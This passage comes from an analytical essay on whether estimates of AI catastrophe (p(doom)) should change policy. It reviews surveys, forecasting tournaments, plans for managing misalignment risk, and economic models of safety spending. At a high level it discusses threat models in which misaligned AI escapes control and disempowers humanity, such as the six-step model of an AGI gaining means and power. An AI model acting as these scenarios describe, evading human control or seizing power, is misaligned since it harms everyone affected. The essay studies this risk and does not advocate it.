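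If there were good arguments that alignment is very hard and needs "heroic coordination", funders could concentrate on spreading those arguments and pressing for cooperation. Karnofsky thinks a huge amount of talent and money could be put to good use on persuasion alone. If there were good arguments that alignment is easier, funders could instead back the countries, companies and people most likely to make wise decisions about powerful AI. That might include paying to speed up AI development in particular places.

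These strategies can conflict, unlike the research projects that harsimony had in mind. Money that speeds up a careful developer may undermine a campaign to get every developer to slow down. But the choice between them depends on how hard alignment is, which is only one factor in p(doom). One adviser might put p(doom) at 20% because alignment is very hard but governments will probably coordinate. Another might put it at 20% because alignment is fairly easy but someone careless may build powerful AI first. By Karnofsky's reasoning, the first adviser would favour coordination and the second would favour helping careful developers, even though their estimates are the same.

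Karnofsky also asks which experiments would change people's minds about the difficulty. Funders could pay to run them or, where AI models aren't yet capable enough, pay for forecasts of the results. Karnofsky also asks how bad a world run by misaligned AI would be compared with other outcomes, and thinks insights about this could be as useful as insights about how likely such a world is. The racing example supports this, since changing the loss from a rival's victory moved the switching point from 2% to 50%.

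### Putera's request for cut-offs

Putera was dissatisfied with the exchange because nobody said at which probabilities the right action changes. In Putera's made-up example of such an answer, an actor would race for AGI with less concern about accidents if the probability were below 2%, definitely not race if it were above 10%, and keep racing in reserve for a last-ditch attempt if it were in between. Shulman's comment contains no such figures. Setting them requires first deciding how likely a rival is to win and how bad that would be, so a particular government could work out its own cut-offs, but no cut-offs apply to everybody.

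Putera thinks that estimates of when AGI will arrive do better by this standard. An article on AI governance matched different actions to different arrival dates, and the only distinction that mattered was whether AGI came before or after about 2030. But harsimony doubts that either kind of estimate would change alignment strategy.

One reason for the difference may be that a date limits which options are available. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is useless if AGI is three years away, however dangerous AGI is. A change in p(doom) affects only how much the treaty is worth. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post from late 2025, also considers timelines more directly relevant to decisions than the probability of an AI takeover, which the commenter sees as a consequence of the variables that matter for the decision.

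Putera's other example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the danger of AI systems that seek power and later raised its risk estimate from about 5% to over 10%. Carlsmith's main point, that people face a "disturbingly substantive risk" of permanently losing control to AI systems, would have been true at either figure. Putera couldn't tell whether the revision changed any of Carlsmith's recommendations.

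But this conclusion is about whether the risk deserves attention, and 5% was already enough for that. The revision from 5% to 10% could matter to a funder. Suppose a $1 billion programme would remove a hundredth of the risk. If the risk is 5%, the programme costs $2 billion for each tenth of a percentage point it removes, and if the risk is 10%, it costs $1 billion. A funder willing to pay at most $1.5 billion per tenth of a point would reject the programme before the revision and accept it afterwards.

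### A model that calls for two plans

Putera knew of only one model of p(doom) that came with concrete advice for funders. It appears in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow. Bates wrote it for a 2022 contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates.

The model uses Carlsmith's structure, in which a catastrophe happens only if six steps all occur. Bates asked 42 readers of forums and blogs interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step, assuming that someone builds AGI and that all the earlier steps have occurred. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. The model covers only AI that escapes human control, so it excludes cases where people deliberately order the AI to do something catastrophic.

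| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
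| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six multiplied together | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates objects that the 18.7% doesn't reflect how much the respondents disagree about each step. Bates borrowed a method that Toby Ord and two colleagues had used on a similar problem in estimates of the number of alien civilisations. It picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six answers and repeats this 5,000 times. Low answers affect the product more than high ones. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates gives 1.6% as a single summary figure.

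Bates thinks the spread matters more to a funder than the summary figure. The risk is probably low, but if it isn't, it is much higher than the average suggests, so a plan designed for a middling risk suits neither case. Bates therefore recommends preparing two plans. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid losing control of it. In a low-risk world, they could treat AI as they treat natural pandemics, relying mostly on good behaviour until something goes wrong and then committing massive resources.

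Bates would also spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, since the answer could save trillions of dollars of unnecessary protection. The most promising question to start with is whether people could stop an AGI that had already acquired some resources. Differing opinions on that question account for nearly all of the gap between the experts' total risk estimate and everyone else's.

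Bates agrees with harsimony about smaller measures. Many cost-effective ways of reducing the risk still have no funding, so deciding whether the risk is 1% or 10% can wait until they do. This is consistent with the advice to prepare two plans, because cheap measures are worth taking at either probability, but giving up much of the benefit of AGI may not be.

Commenters on the essay disputed the 1.6%, which approximates a geometric mean of odds. Calculating that mean exactly would have meant converting each of the 5,000 results to odds, multiplying them together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the answer back to a probability, but Bates's computer couldn't calculate the root. One commenter objected to geometric means with the example of a coin that is equally likely to have a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads. The overall chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two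 probabilities is about 10%.

Bates had taken the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities, which gives the correct 50% for that coin but goes wrong in less symmetrical cases. If the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 0.01%, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, but Bates's method gives about 1%.

An expected-value calculation needs the ordinary average, which for Bates's results is about 9.6%. In the minister's example with three options, doing nothing is the best choice at 1.6%, and adopting the safeguard is best at 9.6%. The same survey answers would therefore lead to different decisions depending on how they are averaged.

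Combining different people's answers is also a problem because it assumes that someone optimistic about one step is no more likely than anyone else to be optimistic about the next. A commenter imagined Aida, who gives 10% for each of six steps, and Bjorn, who gives 99% for each. Multiplying the answers gives a total of one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, so if each is equally likely to be right, the risk is 47%. Picking each of the six answers at random from either person lowers the average to 2.6%, because 63 of the 64 possible combinations include at least one of Aida's low answers.

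Bates called this the strongest argument against the method. After another commenter suggested a check, Bates recalculated the results with each respondent's six answers kept together. The ordinary average rose to about 17.3%, close to the 18.7% that the essay was meant to correct.

I don't think the low headline figure holds up against these objections, but the advice to prepare two plans might, because it depends on how widely the estimates vary. The advice also assumes that someone can find out which plan fits our world before the major decisions are due, and they can't learn that from a survey of 42 people's opinions.

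### Strategists in 2025 and 2026

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, defended something like harsimony's view in 2025, though over a narrower range. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, for example 1% to 40%, and that the right response is to do everything that helps a bit. This includes technical work, governance, and ways to slow AI down if it starts to improve itself rapidly. His own estimate is between 1% and 10%, but he believes that several more pessimistic researchers, including Shulman and Christiano, share this overall strategy. A blogger whose p(doom) is 2.6% has also endorsed it.

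MacAskill was defending a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and call for a global halt. MacAskill notes that someone could logically put the risk at 10% and still believe that only a halt would reduce it, but doesn't know anyone who holds that view. The strategy of doing everything makes sense if the easier measures work. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to fall far short, so the two sides disagree about how much those measures would reduce the risk as well as how large the risk is.

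A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares replied that even a one in ten chance of ruin is unacceptable, since nobody would let their family board a plane with those odds of crashing. By this argument, too, the right strategy is the same across a wide range of estimates, but that strategy is to stop. The comparison holds only if staying home is safe and means giving up little. The colleague acknowledges that people might board the same plane to escape a war zone, though they would be desperate to find another way out.

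Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, puts more weight on how a takeover would happen. It argues that even mildly different stories of AI takeover suggest substantively different research and policy agendas.

The case for slowing down seems to weaken towards the bottom of MacAskill's range. *My AI Vibes are Shifting* describes one person's p(doom) falling from about 5% to about 1%. The writer still considers AI a very serious issue to focus on and understand, but would not necessarily push for a slowdown in the next two years. The post is one person's impression, written in about half an hour, and it doesn't establish that the lower estimate caused this view of a slowdown. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* says that people who have low estimates, or who fear other disasters more, may prefer to do nothing about AI or even to speed it up.

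Yudkowsky wants people to stop using p(doom), partly because the number doesn't depend on any particular action. In a thread reproduced in the LessWrong post, he proposes asking instead what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Commenters complained that this question doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, or whether preventing extinction means lowering the risk to 10%, 1% or zero, but answering it does require naming an option. The post also reports that the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda refused to give an interviewer a number, because asking for off-the-cuff figures "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

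Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, does use probabilities to choose between options, but estimates the risk separately for each level of effort. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, each suited to a different amount of political and corporate will. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which assumes the most will, and 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company has to manage with limited computing power. Taking into account how likely each situation is, Greenblatt concludes that most work should go into advancing Plans C and D. A single p(doom) couldn't support that conclusion, because it wouldn't show how much the risk changes from one plan to the next.

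Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project prefers to aim for the most ambitious option. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he argues for a different Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down, be radically transparent and spread AI broadly. The team behind the plan puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He supports the plan because every alternative looks worse to him, though a minister who heard only the 15% might take it as a reason to reject the plan.

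## The case that the estimates are too unreliable for policy, and the replies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate p(doom) well enough to make it worth arguing about whether 1% and 99% call for the same strategy. Most people who have that argument assume somebody can. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024) called such forecasts "highly misleading" as a guide for governments. They don't object to academics making the forecasts or to companies using them privately. But if a minister's advisers gave estimates of 5% and 40%, Narayanan and Kapoor would want the minister to ask how each adviser got the number, and they think neither adviser would have a good answer.

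### Past cases, theories and track records

A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past cases, by deriving it from a theory, or by showing a good record of past forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but for car insurance a different choice might change the answer by only about 20%. The choice is harder for political events. In 2015, forecasters considering whether Greece would leave the euro could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Extinction caused by AI is even less like anything on record. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents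 that killed many people, but none of these is evidence about whether someone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this method much shakier than the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such AI.

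That leaves personal judgement, and a forecaster's good record on other questions does little to justify trusting it here. Someone who predicts elections well has shown no skill at predicting alien landings, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction. Mistakes about rare events also barely affect scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better under logarithmic scoring, a common rule, and about a trillion under another rule, the Brier score.

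Those totals are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters predict different events, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If both answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under logarithmic scoring. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. That would be a large but feasible tournament. However, it would identify people who overestimate rare events in general, and they might not be the people who overestimate the risk from AI.

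Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also pushes estimates up, because forecasters who assign zero probability to an event that then happens get an infinite penalty. A forecaster with a wide range of estimates does best by reporting the mean, which a few high values can pull well above the median. But an expected-value calculation needs the mean, as the dispute over Bates's survey showed, so this last effect isn't a bias for the minister's purposes.

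### What a government has to justify

Part of the argument would hold even if the forecasts were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies and users who would benefit from such models can demand an explanation, and the government can't give one if its forecasters can't explain their estimate.

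This is a strong objection to banning open models solely because of a 3% risk estimate. It is much weaker against funding research or requiring companies to report accidents, which restrict people's freedom very little. The objection also leaves out the people who would bear the risk. A government that lets a project go ahead may be relying on the belief that the danger is negligible, and someone who thinks the new system could kill them can reasonably reject that belief.

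### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 forecasters, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts in fields related to existential risk. They went through four stages, working in teams to revise their forecasts and their written reasons for them. They could win prizes for the quality of those reasons.

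The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had proposed this method as a remedy for conventional forecasting tournaments, which they considered "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk" because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these medians for AI:

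| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', the same ratio as between the minister's advisers. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more.

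Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since events would not prove them wrong for decades. The forecasters most worried about AI made especially extreme predictions for the distant future, but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were.

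In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants offered more ordinary explanations for the continuing disagreement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime, and another wanted live calls instead of comment threads. A better format might have changed more minds. But the later exercise with 22 people, which the institute designed to find the causes of the disagreement, also left the two sides far apart.

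The expert median may also partly reflect who signed up. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long been concerned about AI.

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate, so these results gave the minister no clear reason to trust one group's view of the long-term risk over the other's. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how much existential risk people expected.

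The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

These scores support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that track records can't yet show whose p(doom) to believe. They also count against two recommendations in the same essay. The first is to give superforecasters more weight than AI experts, if anyone deserves weight at all, but the superforecasters did worse on AI progress. The second is to forecast AI milestones instead of extinction, but the milestone forecasts were the ones that went so wrong.

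Forecasters can be wrong about AI progress without being wrong about its danger, but the superforecasters' own answers connect the two. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. If progress has been faster than they expected, their reasoning implies a higher risk than they gave.

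### How the wording of a question changes the answer

The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose answers depended heavily on how it asked the question. When it asked for a percentage, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, people answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of dying from lightning, 1 in 300,000. The median was then 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI in that survey was 1 in 30 million.

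The first wording produces an estimate high enough to justify the safeguard that is worth adopting above 2%, but the second does not. It is not clear which estimate better reflects what respondents believe. People usually see percentages for events that could easily go either way, such as elections, and long odds for events like winning the lottery, so each format may shift estimates towards the probabilities people associate with it. The list of rare events may also have affected the estimates. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed separating the effects of format and examples by pairing percentages with rare events and odds with common ones.

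An employee of the institute replied that wording probably mattered less in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. A change of format that lowered the experts' 3% estimate by a factor of only a hundred would reduce it to 0.03%.

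### What numbers add to words

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament's data and later joined the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that everyone who discusses AI policy makes forecasts, including people who avoid numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but one reader may take "negligible" to mean 1% and another may take it to mean one in a million.

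Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this argument and reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing a p(doom) of 15% as optimistic. But they were bewildered because she gave a figure. If she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known that she saw a 15% chance of doom.

Hickman's own example shows, perhaps unintentionally, another advantage of using numbers. One person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened, while the second gives it an 80% chance and would go up only to 10.2%. The first person's figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of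 the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it gives a total risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. No one could have spotted the contradiction if the person had just said "very unlikely" each time.

Hickman also wants people to put their reputations at stake. In mid-December 2021, when a *Foreign Policy* headline said Moscow probably wouldn't move on Ukraine, Metaculus users gave an invasion a 34% chance. Their forecast was 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. A government could have used those forecasts, and anyone could check them afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts like this. For AI, the same accountability can expose people who keep misjudging the next two years, but there is no sign so far in the 2025 scores that it identifies who is right about extinction.

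Hickman argues that policymakers should pay more attention to the likely precursors of a catastrophe and to how much risk they are willing to accept than to the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates.

### Uncertainty about the cost of doing nothing

The 2024 essay ends by advising governments not to restrict AI development, arguing that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A commenter asked how its authors could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The commenter was willing to look for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to help if the risk is high as well.

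In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make many products depend on the same models. A single flaw could then affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could also study the models closely. These are real drawbacks with some precedent, but they don't show that restrictions would do more harm than good, since that depends on how much danger the restrictions would prevent.

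Another reader imagined a spaceship full of giant aliens landing on Earth. No reference class or theory would yield a p(doom), but people would still expect the government to keep the aliens away from the population until it understood them better. The example is a good reply to anyone who treats ignorance as a reason to carry on as usual. It is less useful for deciding how much to give up, because halting AI development would mean giving up far more than cordoning off one spaceship.

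Ignorance can be a reason to avoid large bets, though. A discussion of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* gives the example of an action with a 50% chance of gaining two billion units of value and a 50% chance of losing one billion. Its expected value is a gain of half a billion, but if the true chance of success is below one third, the expected value is negative. When the 50% is only a placeholder, it makes sense to investigate first if the decision can wait. If it can't, the minister has to rely on some estimate, whether or not they act.

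### Unreliable numbers and irrelevant numbers

An estimate can be useless to a minister because it is wrong, or because it makes no difference even if it is right. Harford suggests that both problems are common, writing that an accurate forecast is often "both unlikely and insufficient". People often make both criticisms of p(doom) together, but they are separate claims.

Narayanan and Kapoor make only the first claim. They think a government that believed in a 1% risk of catastrophe would have reason to multiply its spending on prevention and to consider stopping AI development, which is why they are so concerned about where the 1% comes from. To that extent they agree with Shulman about the value of a credible estimate, but they doubt that anyone can supply one. harsimony makes roughly the second claim, at least for risks above 1%.

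The two claims lead to different advice. If the estimates matter but are poor, governments should pay for better evidence. *AI as Normal Technology* proposes making it a policy goal to reduce uncertainty, for instance through more research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. If better estimates would change nothing, the money should go to prevention instead. Someone who believes both claims needs a separate argument for each.

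The tournament offers some evidence for the second claim. Despite their different estimates, the experts and the superforecasters both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risks and of 100 new researchers' time. But both groups also divided a hypothetical $50 billion, assuming nobody was yet spending anything on such risks. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second, while the experts still put AI first. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters think AI is underfunded now but don't think it should get the most money overall. So the estimates may matter little when deciding where the next grant goes, but more when dividing a whole budget.

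Harford's argument that forecasts are insufficient rests on the example of a mainframe maker that forecast the demand for computing power but overlooked laptops. He thinks the company should have thrown away its graphs and hired a science-fiction writer. But if its planners had seen a 30% chance that most computing would move to small machines, they would have had good reason to start designing some. So the example doesn't count against giving separate scenarios their own probabilities. Still, no forecasting method could have made the planners think of laptops in the first place, and Hickman agrees that probabilities can't replace scenario planning.

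Harford accepts that forecasts help with decisions when data are plentiful, as with traffic and weather, and points out that people might learn about larger AI disasters by observing smaller ones. But he doubts that trading p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI.

Another commenter on the 2024 essay gives a different reason why even a reliable p(doom) might not help. To judge a policy, a government has to know what would happen without it. This is simple for asteroids, because people can calculate the risk assuming nobody tries to deflect one. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product, so it isn't clear what "no safety work" would mean. The commenter concludes that probabilities are entirely useless here, which goes too far. The minister needs only the difference between two clearly described options,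 and the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues answered for both a world with extra countermeasures and one without.

### Policies meant to work at every estimate

*AI as Normal Technology* recommends robust policies, which would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. The paper calls for governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. It describes many resilience measures as "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press.

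A measure of this kind pays for itself even if AI poses no danger. If it brings other benefits worth B, the condition for adopting it becomes

fpL + B > C

When B is at least as large as C, the measure is worth having at any probability above zero, so the minister's advisers should both support it.

A minister who adopts no-regret policies still has to decide when to stop. Suppose there is a probability p of losing 100, and a no-regret package costs 1, brings 1 in other benefits and removes a tenth of that risk. After adopting it, the minister faces a remaining expected loss of 90p. The safeguard from the earlier example costs 1, has no other benefits and would halve the remaining loss, saving 45p, so it is worth paying for if p is above 2.2%. A minister who adopts only no-regret policies is therefore acting as if p were below 2.2%, even if nobody in the ministry has stated a probability.

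Lawyers and economists have a rule, called maximin, for choosing without probabilities by picking the option with the best worst case. An article in Lawfare describes a widely held view that maximin can justify precautionary regulation when a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. But a minister who applied the rule literally, ignoring probabilities altogether, would do nothing, because the worst case under the safeguard is still a catastrophe, plus the cost of the safeguard. To credit a measure with making catastrophe less likely, the minister has to consider a range of probabilities. The table applies maximin to the earlier example, using each option's expected total at the top of the range.

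| Range considered possible | Do nothing | Safeguard | Halt | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 1 | 1.5 | 9.1 | Do nothing |
| 0% to 10% | 10 | 6 | 10 | Safeguard |
| 0% to 40% | 40 | 21 | 13 | Halt |

The rule always selects the option that is best at the top of the range, so the dispute about p(doom) becomes one about the highest value worth considering. A less extreme rule minimises regret, meaning the most the minister could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight. For a range of 0% to 40%, this rule selects the safeguard, but if the top of the range rises above 42.5%, it selects the halt.

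In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that some risks, possibly including those from AI, have no knowable probability. He warns against maximin where eliminating the worst case would be very costly, give up large benefits or "miracles", or create new risks. A halt to AI development could have all three effects.

Governments could regret some resilience policies. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour promoting competition for now, including through open models, while admitting that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Governments can stop promoting open models later, but they can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would do 100 units of harm, and that releasing open models brings 1 unit of benefit but raises p by a tenth of its value. The expected harm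 from release is 10p, so release is worthwhile only if p is below 10%. An adviser who puts p at 5% would allow it, but one who puts p at 40% wouldn't.

The position has since moved closer to measuring the danger directly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, although they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. They want resilience to become central, with alignment as only one of many defences. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development by automating AI research, and they plan regular tests to give early warning of this. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

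A test result can be much firmer evidence than a guess about 2100, and people who disagree about p(doom) can still agree on the result. But someone has to decide in advance which result would justify a change in policy. That means judging how dangerous the world would be once AI agents could achieve that result, and no one has a reference class for that either.

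## Economic models of how the best policy moves with the risk

Economists who study AI risk mostly take its probability as given, try different values, and calculate how the best policy changes. The example of the minister choosing between a safeguard and a halt used the same method, but with invented costs. Published models use measured figures where they exist, such as the value governments put on a life. They cover how much to spend on safety, whether to build advanced AI at all, when to launch it, how fast to let companies develop it, and whether a state should pause or race.

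### How much to spend on safety

US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person (about $85,000). In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to extinction. Jones also points to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people who caught it or who might have caught it, depending on the estimate. The pandemic cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity, although few people think the country's response was ideal.

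In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. After ten years the danger arrives once, and either everyone dies or life goes on. Future generations count for nothing. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so $10 million is around 180 years' worth. With deliberately low values for the other two inputs, 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%, so it would be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP.

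In the full model, Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
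| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

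Halving the risk nearly halves the optimal level of spending, but doubling the risk raises it by only about 50%. Making spending more effective can raise or lower the optimal level. There is less reason to spend when money achieves little, but when it achieves a lot, a smaller budget provides most of the possible reduction in risk.

Every amount in the table is above 5% of GDP, but under some combinations of assumptions it is best to spend nothing. With the other baseline figures unchanged, Jones's equation gives zero as the best amount when the initial risk is below about 0.24%. The sceptics in the exercise with 22 people put the risk at 0.12% by 2100, so the best amount at their estimate would be zero.

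Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, so Jones concludes that spending on this scale is justified in most scenarios. But it was zero in 33% of the runs. When Jones allowed the risk to go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where the best level was zero fell to 13%.

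These percentages describe the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a 65% chance that the spending is worthwhile. Still, 1% of GDP is about $850 per American per year, far more than anyone spends on AI safety now. A minister who thinks the risk is at least 1%, and that money can remove a fair part of it, can conclude that spending should rise a lot, even without knowing the ideal amount. That conclusion doesn't follow if the minister thinks the risk is tiny or that money can't reduce it.

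### Whether to build advanced AI at all

The spending model assumes that people will develop AI anyway. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for economic growth of 10% a year. With logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the acceptable risk is about 33%. With greater risk aversion, extra consumption loses its value faster and the acceptable risk is 2% or less. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to about 25%.

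The risk a person would accept depends heavily on the shape of the utility function, as a simplified example shows. If a life with 40 years remaining is valued at $10 million, each year is worth about 4.5 times a year's consumption. Suppose AI could multiply consumption by ten, immediately and permanently. With logarithmic utility, annual well-being would rise from 4.5 units to 6.8, so a person would accept up to a 34% risk of death. With the more curved function from Jones's spending model, it would rise only to 5.4. No amount of wealth could raise it above 5.5, so none would justify a risk above 18%. The 2024 figure is lower still, partly because growth takes time and incomes would rise somewhat without AI.

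The value of extra years of life doesn't level off the way the value of extra money does. A second 40 years might be worth nearly as much as the first, so someone who wouldn't risk their life for more money might risk it for a much longer life. Two advisers who agree that the risk is 10% could therefore disagree about building AI because one expects cheaper goods and the other expects a cure for ageing.

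Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare futures in which AI takes over the important decisions. In the best case, its goals match human flourishing and the economy grows as fast as computing power and robots accumulate, perhaps 20% to 30% a year. In the worst cases, humanity goes extinct immediately or later. They find that a planner acting for everyone would pay a lot to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop the technology if the risk couldn't be eliminated.

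The planner's refusal to build AI depends on the assumption that well-being has an upper limit. If well-being can rise forever with consumption, as it does with logarithmic utility, the expected gain from AI can outweigh the expected loss. Even then, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a large amount to make AI safer. Changing the assumption can therefore reverse the decision about whether to build AI, but spending on safety remains worthwhile.

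### When to launch

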